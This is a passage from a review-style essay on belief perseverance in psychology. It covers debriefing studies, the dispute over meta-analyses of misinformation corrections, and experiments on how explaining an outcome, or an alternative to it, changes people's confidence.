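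Wegner and colleagues also list studies in which asking people for an explanation did not increase perseverance. These include experiments by Fleming and Arrowood (1979) and by Anderson, in *Inoculation and counterexplanation debiasing techniques in the perseverance of social theories*. (Counterexplanation means explaining why a different outcome might occur.) Anderson's paper is a surprising inclusion because, according to its summary, earlier research had shown that explanations contribute to perseverance, but its own experiment could still have found no such effect.

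Reviewers disagree about what Fleming and Arrowood found. Miketta reports that people who explained their own performance kept more of the false impression than people who only had time to think about it, and that those who gave more reasons kept more of it, which is the opposite of what the list implies. The two readings may rest on different comparisons, since the experiment also included people who were kept too busy to think. It would be rash to count this study firmly for either side.

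The results from the distracted participants are more informative. After hearing their scores, these participants counted backwards from 200 in threes until the experimenter retracted the feedback. They kept less of the false impression than participants who had not been distracted. According to Miketta, some researchers take this as evidence against anchoring, because distracted people usually rely on anchors more. This result fits the idea that people need time to think of reasons, but it would also fit the denial account if the counting made people remember their scores less well.

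### How well each account fits

One defence of the explanation account is that people in the studies on the list had already explained the feedback to themselves, so asking them to explain it added nothing. This may well be true of the suicide-note task, where a surprising score would make most people wonder why they got it. It is less convincing for firefighters, a subject few students would think about unprompted, and asking for an explanation did add something there. On this view, asking should make the most difference when people have the least reason to explain things on their own. Anderson's experiment on inoculation fits this badly, because it also concerned social theories, yet it is on the list. If defenders can attribute every failure to silent explaining, it is hard to see what result would count against the account.

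A better reason to expect mixed results is that asking for an explanation could strengthen a belief, weaken it or leave it unchanged, depending on how easily the reasons come. In *Belief Perseverance*, Nestler (2010) asked people to list either a few or many reasons for an outcome they had read about, then told them the report was false. Those who had listed many reasons showed no perseverance. Listing many reasons is hard, and the difficulty may have made the outcome seem less likely, much as an unfamiliar disease seemed less likely to people who struggled to imagine it. Some of the studies on the list may have asked for more than people could comfortably produce.

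The denial account also doesn't easily explain why thorough debriefings work as often as they do. They should fail more often if remembering a denied statement were enough to make people believe it. In *Debriefing works*, a 2023 study of fake news stories, people returned a week after a detailed debriefing. They were more likely to say they remembered the fake stories they had seen before than new fake stories, but they found the old ones less believable. Greenspan and Loftus describe a similar result from an experiment that gave some people a false childhood memory of riding in a hot air balloon. After the debriefing, over half of them gave up the memory, and another 38% kept traces of it but no longer believed it. Only one participant still remembered the ride and believed it had happened.

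A defender of the denial account could reply that these people were asked about the very thing the experimenter had denied. Someone asked whether she rode in a balloon can recall being told that she didn't. But the debriefing in the suicide-note experiment never told participants how good they were at judging the notes, so someone may be quite certain that her score was false and still overestimate her ability. The denial account is therefore most plausible when the question is about something people could infer from the retracted claim.

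In the firefighter experiments, the experimenters denied only that their two examples were real. They said they didn't know whether risk-takers make better firefighters. Students could accept this and still keep a general belief, which they now supported with thoughts about burning buildings. Those who had written down a general cause kept more of their belief. Remembering a denial doesn't explain this very well, and neither does anchoring, since the students had seen no percentages to use as anchors.

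Miketta also cites an experiment by Johnson and Seifert (1994) in which information that offered a cause for an event continued to affect people's judgments after it was retracted, while information that was merely mentioned did not. If remembering a retracted statement were enough, both kinds should have had an effect, which suggests that causal thinking contributes. But in the same research, an immediate retraction worked no better than one that came five minutes later, so the effect evidently doesn't require a long period of reflection.

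### What the dispute leaves standing

Anderson and Wegner both rely on the finding that people keep part of a belief after the evidence for it has been discredited. They disagree about the cause, and the evidence fits a mixture. A false score may influence an estimate simply because it comes to mind, while a belief about how the world works may last because the person holding it has found reasons for it. Both causes could easily have been at work in the suicide-note experiments.

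The claim that explaining strengthens perseverance is less secure. Its best direct support among these studies is the composite result from 40 students, and the correlations are compatible with it. But in several experiments, asking people for an explanation reportedly made no difference. It seems more likely than not that explaining strengthens perseverance when the subject is unfamiliar and a reason comes easily, but a single experiment with ten people per group is too small to give a reliable estimate of how much.

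Even in the second firefighter experiment, being asked to explain could look like a minor influence on perseverance or the main one, depending on the measure. On perceived criterion validity, the gap among students who had only a debriefing was 72% as large as the gap among those who had also explained the relationship. It was 53% as large on predictions about new test questions, and only 21% as large on predictions about new trainees.

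To test the two accounts against each other, an experimenter could tell half the participants beforehand that the case histories were fictitious and tell the other half only afterwards, then ask half of each group to explain the relationship. If the denial account is complete, explaining should make no difference in either group. If the explanation account is complete, people who were warned early and not asked to explain should end up believing what the control group believes. The experimenter would also need some people who explained the relationship and never learned that it was invented, and far more than ten students in each group.

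## What pooled studies and later research on corrections show

### From debriefing to correcting misinformation

Experimenters who debrief participants and editors who print corrections both want to undo beliefs they encouraged. Miketta describes research on correcting misinformation as a fairly recent addition to the work on belief perseverance, and Greenspan and Loftus point out that experiments in the two fields have much the same design. Misinformation researchers call the lasting influence of a retracted claim the continued influence effect.

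Researchers often test the effect of corrections with an invented news story. In Johnson and Seifert's version, an early message suggests that carelessness caused a warehouse fire, and a later message corrects this. People still tend to reason as if someone had been careless. According to *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures*, this happens even when people demonstrably remember the correction.

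Miketta notes that the correction in the fire story retracts only one detail, whereas the debriefing in a perseverance experiment retracts everything. Someone who stops believing in the carelessness still has a fire to explain, and so has a reason to keep using the old explanation. The students who learned that both firefighters were invented had nothing left to explain. The two effects may therefore have partly different causes, even though later reviews often combine them.

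### The 2017 meta-analysis

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies into an average, usually giving more weight to the more precise ones. This is useful in research on belief perseverance because the experiments are often tiny. The studies use different scales, so the analyst converts each result into d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. However, the average can hide large differences between studies. If a correction works very well in half the studies and does nothing in the other half, the average will be a moderate effect that occurred in neither half.

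*Debunking* (Chan, Jones and colleagues, 2017) combined 52 effect sizes from 6,878 participants. Seeing misinformation had a very large effect on belief (d = 2.41 to 3.08), and correcting it had a large one (d = 1.14 to 1.33). But people who received a correction still believed the false claim 0.75 to 1.06 standard deviations more strongly than people who had never seen it. If beliefs follow a bell curve, the average corrected person believed the claim more strongly than about 77% to 86% of those who never saw it.

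Dividing one of these averages by another would not reliably show what share of a false belief survives correction, because the averages probably come from different sets of studies. Within a single study, the part of the effect that the correction removes and the part that persists should add up to the original effect. Here, even the highest estimates of the two parts add up to only 2.39, slightly less than the lowest estimate of the original effect.

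Chan, Jones and colleagues also found that misinformation persisted more strongly, and corrections worked less well, when people had generated reasons in support of the false claim. This fits the idea that explaining a belief helps it survive. However, the finding is a correlation across studies, so it cannot show that generating the reasons caused the extra persistence. The studies that asked for reasons may have differed from the rest in other ways, such as using more believable claims or giving people longer to think, and either could make a belief harder to correct. The finding is still useful evidence because it comes from many more people than the 40 in the second firefighter experiment.

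### The dispute over science misinformation

Two of the same researchers later looked only at misinformation about science. In *A meta-analysis of correction effects in science-relevant misinformation*, Chan and Albarracín (2023) reported that attempts to debunk it were, on average, unsuccessful. The average effect was d = 0.19 (95% confidence interval −0.06 to 0.43), which is compatible with no effect because the interval includes zero. They later found mistakes in how they had coded some studies and corrected the average to 0.11 (−0.04 to 0.26).

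The average combines two measurements, so it doesn't by itself show that correcting false claims about science is pointless. The first is the correction effect, or how far belief falls after a correction. The second is how much of the misinformation's influence remains, which Chan and Albarracín gave a minus sign before averaging it with the first.

*Meaningless Means #4* (Simmons, 2025), a post on the research methods blog Data Colada, criticizes Chan and Albarracín's measure by comparing it to a way of judging a diet. If a person wants to lose ten pounds and loses five, nobody would average the five pounds lost with the five not lost and conclude that the diet did nothing. Similarly, suppose a fake article raises people's belief that eating ants cures COVID by 40 points, and a correction lowers it by 20. The correction removed half of that increase, but its effect on Chan and Albarracín's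 measure is zero.

Simmons separated the two kinds of result and found clear evidence that people corrected their beliefs (d = 0.48) and that part of the misinformation's influence persisted (d = 0.39). The overall average was slightly positive largely because the dataset contained more results showing correction.

Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025) made the same objection in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, which appeared in the journal that had published the meta-analysis. They thought the mistake mattered because, by their estimate, about 35% of the papers citing the meta-analysis had used it as evidence that corrections have little or no effect.

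In their reply to that critique, Chan and Albarracin (2025) say they never suggested that corrections have no effect. They wanted to measure whether corrections eliminate a misconception, not merely reduce it. They also say their main aim was to find out when corrections work better or worse, and for that they wanted as many results as possible. Only 28% of the experiments reported both measurements, so using just one would have meant discarding many studies.

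They also argue that each set of results is biased on its own. Researchers who study corrections seem to leave failed corrections unpublished, while researchers who study persistence seem to leave out cases where little persisted. The combined results look more balanced. This is a good reason to suspect that both separate averages are too high, but not to combine them. Opposite biases cancel out only if they are about the same size, and even then the result would average two different things.

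Chan and Albarracin also re-counted the 52 citing papers and found that only six, or about 12%, misreported their result. Their count seems too low. For instance, they did not count as a misreport a paper that called debunking "rarely effective at best", because it referred to their combined measure rather than the correction effect. Most readers would still take that phrase to mean that corrections hardly ever work.

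Butler and Simmons are right that corrections of science misinformation work to some extent. Chan and Albarracín also find an effect, which they estimate at 0.39, with an interval from 0.28 to 0.50. This is much lower than the 1.14 to 1.33 in the 2017 analysis. But Chan and Albarracín are right that a study can make a correction look more successful than it is if it measures only how far belief falls and not how much of the false belief is left.

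The dispute also affects their conclusions about when corrections work. They found that corrections worked better when they were detailed, when the topic was likely to be familiar, and when the issue was not politically polarised. But according to their reply, social psychologists usually measure persistence and cognitive psychologists usually measure correction. Persistence counts against a correction on the combined scale, so anything more common in social psychologists' studies could appear to make corrections fail, unless the analysis accounts for the type of measurement.

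Some of the individual figures are also strange. The study-by-study list published with the 2023 analysis, which may predate the coding fixes, includes a correction of misinformation about the HPV vaccine with an effect of 10.07 standard deviations. In the same experiment, the same kind of correction had an effect of −1.70 on climate misinformation. An average of results like these is of little use for predicting what a particular correction will do, and Simmons advises against citing even the separate averages. The same caution applies to the 2017 range of 0.75 to 1.06, which is evidence that false beliefs often partly survive correction, but not a good guide to how much of any given belief will survive.

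Albarracín and Briony Swire-Thompson, one of Butler's co-authors, helped write a consensus statement for the American Psychological Association that appeared two weeks after the exchange. In that statement, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* (2025), van der Linden, Albarracín and colleagues write that debunking generally reduces misperceptions without eliminating them, and works best when it gives a detailed reason why the claim is wrong.

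### Corrections that backfire

Corrections are often incomplete, meaning that people believe the false claim less afterwards but still more than if they had never encountered it. Corrections rarely backfire by making people believe the claim more than they did before the correction.

The combined measure in the 2023 analysis makes it easy to confuse backfire with a correction that only partly works. Chan and Albarracin write that a negative value would signal backfire. But if the correction about eating ants had removed only 15 of the 40 points, leaving 25, the average of 15 and −25 would be −5 even though people's belief had fallen.

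Psychologists began to worry about backfire partly because of experiments by Nyhan and Reifler in 2010, in which some corrections of political claims seemed to strengthen the beliefs of people who wanted the claims to be true. Wood and Porter (2019) then tested corrections of 52 statements on 10,100 people. None of the corrections backfired, and people's answers became more accurate on average, according to The Logic of Science's *Is the “backfire effect” real?* (2026). A few individuals may still have come to believe a claim more strongly, but these results make it unlikely that backfire is a normal response to being corrected.

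Researchers have found little evidence that corrections backfire by making false claims more familiar. This is another concern about corrections because they have to repeat the false claim, and people tend to believe familiar claims more. Prike, Blackley and colleagues (2023), in *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections*, explain that the risk should be greatest when the correction is the first place people hear the claim.

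Wegner and colleagues theorized that denying a statement leaves people with the idea and only a weak mental note that it is false. If that note had almost no effect, correcting an unfamiliar claim should often make people believe it. This seems to be rare, so the note must usually have a considerable effect, at least when people are asked about the exact claim that the correction denied.

### How well modern debriefings work

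Recent tests of debriefing have had mixed results, depending on what the debriefing had to undo. It works well on false memories. In the experiment reported in *Unringing the bell* (2024), 52% of participants came to believe in an event that had not happened. About 7% still believed in it immediately after the debriefing, and 8% did three days later. Fewer participants, about 14%, came to remember the event, and that share fell more slowly, to 11% after the debriefing and 6% three days later.

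Greenspan and Loftus found that debriefing was much more effective when it named the false detail. One of their misleading questions suggested that a thief had stolen a camera, when the stolen item was a wallet. Of the participants who initially said it was a camera, 76% said so again about a week later with no debriefing, 65% after an ordinary debriefing, and 18% after the longer debriefing, which named the camera as false.

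The longer debriefing did not mention the woman's jacket. Of the people who had originally got its colour wrong, 74% got it wrong again after the longer debriefing, compared with 78% after an ordinary debriefing and 77% after none. Learning about memory errors in general seems to have helped very little by itself, since people still had to work out which of their own memories were wrong.

People who received the process debriefing in the suicide-note experiments did not have that difficulty, because they knew exactly which score was false. Misra tested something similar in three experiments in 1992, which Chan and Albarracín included in their list. After a conventional debriefing, the false information still had effects of 0.81, 1.06 and 1.11 standard deviations. After a more explicit debriefing, the effect fell to 0.35 in the first experiment and close to zero in the other two. The samples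 were small, with about 30 to 50 people in each comparison, but the results support the earlier finding that a fuller debriefing removes more of a false impression.

The modern studies most similar to the suicide-note experiments are Miketta's, in which people received threatening feedback about their intelligence, attractiveness or likability. *Debriefed but still troubled?* (Miketta and Friese, 2019) added a sixth study, in which a long personal debriefing worked better than the earlier debriefings. Across all six studies, debriefing reduced the harm somewhat, but some of the bad feelings lasted two weeks or longer.

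In an earlier analysis of four of these studies, Miketta combined measures of mood, self-esteem and how people saw themselves. Before any debriefing, people given negative feedback scored 0.65 standard deviations worse than those given positive feedback or none. Among people who had been debriefed, the gap was still 0.55. When people with and without a debriefing were compared directly, the debriefed group scored 0.22 better, with an interval from 0.01 to 0.42, so the benefit could have been negligible.

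These measures differ from the main question in research on perseverance, which is how well people think they would do at the task. The closest is how people saw themselves, and the effect on it remained significant when Miketta analysed it separately. But single studies can mislead in either direction. In one, people who had received negative feedback rated themselves at 4.33 without a debriefing and 4.69 after a written one, while those who had received positive feedback rated themselves at 4.76. Miketta counts the written debriefing as ineffective because the improvement was not statistically significant. But the averages suggest that it removed most of the damage, and with fewer than 30 people in a typical group, the study could easily have missed a real improvement.

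### Whether anyone has repeated the classic experiments

Nobody seems to have published a large, preregistered replication of either the suicide-note experiments or the firefighter experiments. (In a preregistered study, researchers commit to a method and analysis before collecting the data.) Researchers have done more to replicate the continued influence effect. For example, *I know It's false* (Laurent, Kosinski and Rusinek, 2023) reports a replication study of Johnson and Seifert's work.

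Other researchers have rerun versions of the firefighter experiment on a small scale. Chan and Albarracín's list includes a 1996 set by Wright and three colleagues, with about 40 people in each comparison. In four fairly standard versions, the groups that had seen opposite evidence still differed after the debriefing by 0.94, 1.23, 1.68 and 3.77 standard deviations. All four show perseverance, so the original finding was probably not a fluke. But the effects vary in size more than chance would easily explain, so the typical size is hard to estimate.

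Perseverance also disappeared in some of Wright's conditions, such as one in which 154 people took part in a discussion. Outside the laboratory, people who lose the evidence for a belief can often talk to others about it, so an experiment in which each student sits alone with a page of her own reasons may exaggerate how persistent such beliefs usually are.

Researchers have tested the specific role of explanation even less. The most useful studies, such as the second firefighter experiment, compare people who explained a claim with people who did not, within the same experiment. In Chan and Albarracín's list, an experiment by Davies in 1997 has a result in the same direction, with a remaining effect of 2.27 standard deviations for people who generated their own explanation and 0.38 for people with none. But in Davies's second experiment the figures are 2.62 with an explanation and 7.00 without.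 A difference of seven standard deviations between two groups in a sample of 24 people is implausible, and more likely reflects a coding error or some oddity of the data than a real reversal. Either way, it would be unwise to rely on these two experiments without a larger one.

Research on cognitive dissonance shows why a replication would be worthwhile. The theory predicts that people who freely agree to argue against their own opinion will change it more than people who have no choice. The Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance* reports that in a test by many laboratories, people's opinions changed, but having a choice made no difference. Similarly, there is good evidence for belief perseverance, in which beliefs partly survive the loss of their supporting evidence, but a large replication might find that explaining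 the beliefs makes no difference to how well they survive.

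## Why explaining raises confidence, and what a second explanation does

Psychologists have three main accounts of why explaining a hypothetical outcome makes people think it more likely. These accounts often lead to the same prediction when people explain only one outcome, so in the most useful experiments people also explain a different one. This is called counterexplanation, and it is the main method researchers have used to reduce the effect.

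### Three accounts

Suppose a psychologist asks a woman to explain why a new café in her town might close within a year. She knows that the rent is high and that a chain has a branch nearby. She also knows that the owner ran a café elsewhere for ten years and that the place is busy at weekends. She writes a paragraph about the rent and the chain, and then gives closure a higher probability than she would have before writing it.

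According to the availability account, she does this because she has just been thinking about the rent and the chain, so they come to mind first when she makes her estimate. The owner's experience and the busy weekends come to mind less easily, or not at all, so most of what she considers points towards closure. Hirt and Markman call this the dominant account. Anderson and New apply it to belief perseverance in *Argument availability as a mediator of social theory perseverance*. On their view, how firmly people hold a belief may depend on which causal arguments come to mind most readily.

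In *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment*, Koehler argues that people temporarily assume the hypothesis is true and see how well it accounts for the evidence. Once the woman supposes that the café has closed, she sees the facts differently. Busy weekends now suggest an empty room from Monday to Friday, and ten years in another town suggest habits that won't suit this one. If she looks for more information, she looks for things that would help explain a closure. She becomes confident because closure fits what she knows, and she doesn't ask whether survival would fit just as well.

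If Koehler is right, anything that makes her treat the closure as true should have this effect, even if she doesn't write an explanation. This would explain why Carroll's students changed their election predictions just as much when they imagined the result without explaining it. Koriat, Fiedler and Bjork (2006) go further and propose that people overestimate how likely an outcome is when a question merely states it along with a condition, such as "Will oil pass a certain price if Iran stops exporting it?"

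The third account is mental simulation. The woman imagines that winter comes, fewer people go out, the owner pays the rent late, and the landlord loses patience. She can easily imagine how the café would close, so she judges the closure likely. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky called this way of judging the simulation heuristic. Hirt and Markman, who favour this account, add that people tend to stop once they have a plausible story, so she never tries to imagine a year in which the café does well.

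Unlike in the availability account, the person constructs the story instead of retrieving it from memory. In practice the accounts overlap a good deal. A woman who imagines the café's last winter is also supposing that it closes, and she will probably remember what she imagined when she estimates how likely it is to close.

### What a second explanation should do

If the woman also has to explain why the café might survive, all three accounts predict that she will think closure less likely than she did after the first explanation. On the availability account, she now has reasons on both sides in mind, and her estimate settles somewhere between the two. On Koehler's account, she has to stop assuming that the café closed, and the facts no longer look so one-sided. On the simulation account, she finds that survival is about as easy to imagine as closure, then realises that the future is harder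 to predict than she thought. She may go on to consider outcomes nobody has mentioned, such as the owner selling to the chain.

The predictions differ when the second explanation supports the same outcome as the first. Suppose she explains why the café might close within a year, and then why it might close within three months. She has thought only of reasons for closure, so availability should not make her less confident. But imagining a second ending might still remind her that she doesn't know what will happen, and she may then start to think of other endings.

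Suppose we ask her to explain a far-fetched alternative, such as how the café might become the most famous in the country. She will probably fail to come up with anything she believes. If she judges by ease of simulation, that failure could leave her as sure as before that the café will close, or surer. The prediction from Koehler's account is less clear, because she has dropped her original assumption but the new one fits the facts badly.

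### Reasons against one's own answer

Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Reasons for Confidence*, suspected that people are overconfident because they concentrate on evidence for the answer they have chosen. They asked 73 paid volunteers general-knowledge questions with two possible answers, such as whether the Sabines belonged to ancient India or ancient Rome. The volunteers chose an answer and gave the probability that it was right. They answered the first set of questions without listing reasons, but before answering each question in the next set, they listed every reason they could think of for and against each answer, which took about three minutes.

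Listing reasons made their confidence considerably more accurate. Most of the remaining overconfidence was in answers they thought at least 90% likely to be right.

The improvement might have come from thinking harder, regardless of which reasons people wrote. So in a second experiment, 200 other volunteers chose an answer and then wrote one reason for it, one reason against it, or one of each. Writing a reason against the answer improved calibration, although by less than the full list had in the first experiment. Writing a reason for it made almost no difference, presumably because people had already thought of one. Asking people to explain something they already believe may therefore add little to their confidence.

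People who wrote one reason of each kind improved only slightly, and the improvement was not statistically significant. This is surprising, because they had also written a reason against their answer. But their reasons against it were often weaker, and only qualified or cast doubt on the supporting reason instead of standing on their own. Koriat and his colleagues then had 44 more people write a reason for each of the two answers before choosing one, and found no improvement.

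These failures count against the availability account, since people had just written down reasons on both sides. But they are not decisive, because the first of the two groups improved a little, and a modest difference between groups could be partly chance.

In the first experiment, people also rated the strength of each reason they listed. Their confidence had a correlation of 0.66 with the strength of their first reason for the answer they chose, but about zero with the strength of their reasons against it. Having to look for contrary reasons seems to have made people less confident in general, but strong contrary reasons lowered their confidence no more than weak ones did. This is harder to reconcile with the idea that people weigh whatever reasons come to mind.

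### Explaining the opposite

In the general-knowledge experiments, people listed separate reasons. In the paper on inoculation and counterexplanation, Anderson asked people for a complete second explanation. *Sequential and simultaneous multiple explanation* (Litchfield and Fan, 2007) describes this as the first explicit test of asking for one.

Anderson again used invented data about firefighters. After explaining one relationship and being debriefed, some participants also explained the opposite one (counterexplanation). This significantly reduced the influence of the first explanation, but they still leaned towards the relationship they had explained first. Other participants explained both relationships before seeing any data. Anderson called this inoculation, and it worked as well as counterexplanation.

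Litchfield and Fan also report that people who wrote one explanation believed in a stronger relationship than people who wrote none, but Wegner and colleagues count this paper among those in which explaining made no difference. The paper is therefore better evidence that a second explanation weakens a belief than that a first one strengthens it.

*Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) studied how people with strong opinions read new evidence. *How to overcome bias* (Stafford, 2017) describes one of its two experiments, in which supporters and opponents of the death penalty read research on whether it deters murder. In an earlier study, people on both sides had rated the research that agreed with them as better and ended up with more extreme views.

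This time, the researchers asked some participants to be as objective and unbiased as possible, like a judge or juror, but these participants were just as biased as people in the earlier experiment. The researchers asked others to consider, at each step, whether they would have rated a study the same way if it had produced the opposite result. These participants didn't favour the studies that agreed with them, and their views didn't become more extreme.

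The other experiment, on how people test their impressions of someone's personality, had a similar result. In both, Lord and colleagues also tried materials that made the opposite possibility more noticeable without telling anyone to consider it. These too worked better than asking people to be fair.

The death penalty experiment fits Koehler's account well, because the bias was in how people read the evidence. A supporter of the death penalty who assumes that it deters murder will look for flaws in a study that found no deterrence. Imagining the same study with the opposite result makes it harder to judge its method by a different standard. But the participants never had to explain why the death penalty might not deter murder, so the experiment is not quite a test of a second explanation. It also doesn't show that only a different method of judging evidence can help. Hirt and Markman cite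 a 1995 experiment by Schuette and Fazio in which people no longer favoured evidence that suited their views when they expected to justify their judgments to others and have them compared with those of experts.

### Why two outcomes are not enough

Most experiments on counterexplanation had only two outcomes, so they couldn't show why it works. Suppose the woman has explained both closure and survival and now thinks each about equally likely. Three different processes could have led her to that answer. She may have averaged the two sets of reasons, as the availability account predicts. She may have been confused and chosen the middle of the scale. Or she may have thought about the café's future afresh and found both outcomes easy to imagine.

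Hirt and Markman saw that a third outcome could distinguish between these possibilities. Suppose people rate the café's prospects on a scale from closure, through carrying on as it is, to expansion. One group explains closure and carrying on, and another explains expansion and carrying on. If people average the outcomes they explain, the first group should be gloomier than the second. If they are confused, both groups should choose the middle. If they simulate other outcomes for themselves, both groups should give the same answer, the outcome that seems easiest to imagine, which need not be the middle.

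In Hirt and Markman's firefighter study, some groups explained a single relationship, and others explained two of the three possibilities (positive, negative or none), in every combination and order.

If students who gave two explanations had ended up halfway between the averages of the groups who gave only one, those who explained the negative relationship and no relationship would have averaged about 7, the neutral point of the scale. Those who explained the positive relationship and no relationship would have averaged about 9.1. The actual averages were about 8.4 and 8.5 respectively, both close to the control group's. With around 50 students in each of these combined groups, a two-point gap between them would have been easy to detect.

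The answers were also significantly above 7, so the students hadn't just moved to the middle of the scale. They were as confident in their answers as the other students, and their reasons contained about as many words like "perhaps" as those of students who had explained one relationship. The order of the two explanations made no difference, although Anderson had found that people continued to favour the first.

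The reasons the students gave for their ratings are also evidence against averaging. Students who had explained one relationship mentioned an average of 1.29 of the three possibilities, mostly the one they had explained. Those who had explained two mentioned 1.58, and they were about as likely to mention the relationship they hadn't explained as one they had. But the control group, who explained nothing, mentioned 1.55. So the second explanation seems to have brought students back to considering as many possibilities as usual, rather than more. People apparently consider alternatives by default, and explaining a single possibility makes them do so less.

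### Two explanations for the same team

Hirt and Markman's second study tested whether a second explanation works by changing what people remember. They gave 548 students detailed facts about two invented high school football teams that were about to play each other. Some students explained why one team might win, either narrowly or by a wide margin, and some of them then explained a second result. Everyone predicted the outcome of the game and listed the facts they could remember, marking which team each fact favoured.

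The most informative group of students explained two wins by the same team, one narrow and one convincing. This is like explaining why the café might close within a year, and then why it might close within three months. These students should have had many reasons in mind why that team would win and few why the other would. If people predict from what they remember, these students should have been as biased as those who explained only one win.

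Their memories were still lopsided. Of the facts that students recalled as favouring one team, 62% favoured Medway in the control group, compared with 69% among students who had explained two Medway wins and 56% among those who had explained two Norwood wins. But the predictions of students who had explained two wins were much less lopsided than those of students who had explained only one. On a scale where positive numbers favour Medway and the units are roughly standard deviations, the average prediction was −0.58 after explaining only a convincing Norwood win and −0.01 after explaining two Norwood wins. The corresponding averages for Medway were 0.40 and 0.10. Neither group that had explained two wins differed significantly in its predictions from the control group, which averaged −0.17.

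The Norwood result is more impressive than the Medway one. Students who had explained only a narrow Medway win averaged 0.12, about the same as those who had explained both Medway wins, so the second explanation may only have drawn attention to a narrower margin. But students who had explained only a narrow Norwood win averaged −0.25, while those who had explained both Norwood wins averaged −0.01, which is further towards Medway than the narrow win alone took people. Oddly, explaining both Norwood wins left people slightly more favourable to Medway than people who had explained nothing, though that difference could easily be chance.

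Before asking for the second explanation, the experimenters reminded students that nobody knew yet how the game would turn out. Students who explained only one result did mathematics problems instead and got no reminder. The reminder could account for some of the improvement, since it is itself a reason to be less confident. The firefighter study has the same weakness, because its experimenters told students before their second explanation that the relationship they had explained first was obviously not the only possible one.

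The study is strong evidence that people can correct their predictions while still remembering a biased selection of facts. It is weaker evidence against the availability account as a whole, because Anderson and New focus on causal arguments. A student may remember mainly facts that favour Norwood and still easily think of an argument for Medway, and lists of remembered facts wouldn't show this.

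### A race with seven teams

The third study avoids both problems, and its participants gave probabilities instead of ratings. In May and June 1993, Hirt and Markman recruited 115 people who followed baseball and gave them information about the seven teams in one division of the National League. A control group explained nothing. Everyone else explained why the Montreal Expos might finish first, and most then explained why a second team might, either the St. Louis Cardinals, the Chicago Cubs, the Florida Marlins or a team of their choice. The Marlins were playing their first season, and the control group expected them to finish last or close to it.

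People then gave the probability that the Expos would finish first and predicted the order of all seven teams. In the table, a lower number for predicted place means a better finish.

| What people explained | Probability of the Expos finishing first | Predicted place of the Expos | Predicted place of the Philadelphia Phillies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46% | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| Expos | 69% | 1.6 | 3.2 |
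| Expos, then Cardinals | 45% | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| Expos, then Cubs | 51% | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Expos, then Marlins | 64% | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| Expos, then a team of their choice | 45% | 3.0 | 2.0 |

Explaining an Expos victory raised its judged probability by 23 percentage points. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 2.6 should have the same effect, but these people had received the same information as the control group. Each group had only about 19 people, and the test statistic implies a margin of error of about 13 points either way. Even a 10-point rise would be large for one short explanation, especially among people who knew the sport. Those who knew most about baseball seem to have been less affected. Among people who explained only an Expos victory, those who scored higher on a baseball quiz tended to give the Expos a lower chance of winning.

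Explaining a second team's victory removed nearly all of the increase when that team was the Cardinals, the Cubs or one people had chosen themselves, but hardly any when it was the Marlins. Everyone who gave a second explanation did about the same amount of writing and received nearly the same instructions, so neither the effort nor a general hint that other teams might win can explain the difference. In general, the less plausible people found the second team's victory, the more likely they thought the Expos were to win.

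The predicted order of the teams shows what people were thinking about. People who explained a Cubs victory didn't rank the Cubs significantly higher than others did, and those who explained a Cardinals victory didn't rank the Cardinals significantly higher. But both groups ranked the Phillies higher. The Phillies were leading the division at the time, though neither group had been asked to explain a Phillies victory.

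This is the best evidence for the simulation account. If people had relied on the reasons they had just written down, the Cubs or the Cardinals should have benefited. People may also give a named possibility more weight than one they have to think of themselves, but that too would have helped the Cubs and the Cardinals. Someone trying to please the experimenter would not respond to a question about the Cubs by rating the Phillies higher. Explaining one believable rival seems to have reminded people that the race was open, and they then thought of the most obvious rival, the Phillies.

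It is less certain that the second explanation made people think more carefully than they would have done without any explanation. The Phillies did better in these groups than among people who had explained only the Expos, but not significantly better than in the control group. As with the firefighters, a second explanation may simply have undone the damage from the first. (The Phillies did go on to win the division.)

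All three accounts can partly explain the failure with the Marlins. Few arguments for the Marlins would come to mind, a Marlins victory would fit the scouting reports badly, and it would be hard to imagine a new team winning enough games. But the result rules out the idea that supposing something else for a few minutes is enough to free people from the first supposition. The alternative has to be one they can take seriously. Litchfield and Fan cite a 2004 study by Hirt and others that replicated this finding, also with sports predictions. They point out that sports fans can judge plausibility from past results and expert forecasts, and that what makes an alternative plausible without such a record isn't well established.

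### When looking for alternatives backfires

Considering one alternative can help, but asking people for many can backfire, as Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker reported in 2002 in work on hindsight bias. *Metacognitive Experiences and the Intricacies of Setting People Straight* (Schwarz, Sanna and colleagues, 2007) attributes this to the difficulty of producing many alternatives. Difficulty also seemed to matter when people tried to imagine unfamiliar symptoms. The woman in the town could easily name two ways for the café to survive, but by the seventh she would be struggling, and might conclude that there are not many.

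Schwarz and colleagues describe a study by Sanna and Schwarz of students taking their first exam in a psychology course. Some made predictions 28 days before the exam and others about five minutes before. They listed either no thoughts, or three or twelve thoughts about succeeding or about failing. Students found three thoughts easy to produce and twelve difficult.

Four weeks before the exam, students who listed nothing were as optimistic as those who gave three reasons for success. Five minutes before it, students who listed nothing were as pessimistic as those who gave three reasons for failure. Apparently students already thought about success when the exam was far away and about failure when it was close, so listing such thoughts added nothing. Similarly, Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff found that writing a supporting reason had no effect. But when students had to list twelve thoughts,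 those who listed thoughts about success expected to do worse than those who listed thoughts about failure.

Schwarz and colleagues cite several results against a simpler explanation, that the later items on a long list are worse and weak reasons persuade nobody. In one experiment, people recalled times when they had been assertive, and experimenters told them that the unfamiliar background music might interfere with their memory. These people could blame the music for any difficulty, and they judged themselves more assertive the more examples they recalled. In another experiment, people who wrote a long list of arguments did not find it more persuasive than a short one, but people who only read the arguments did, so the extra arguments were evidently good enough to persuade a reader.

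Counterexplanation can work even when it is difficult. The volunteers who had to write one reason against their own answer found this harder than writing one in favour, but it still improved their calibration. In the first of the general-knowledge experiments, people listed all the reasons they could think of and also improved. But they could stop when they ran out, and on average they gave only about three reasons per question, whereas a fixed quota of ten or twelve forces people to continue after they run out of easy ideas. So someone who wants to correct for having explained one outcome would probably do better to explain one or two believable alternatives than to attempt a long list.

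### Explaining alternatives together or in turn

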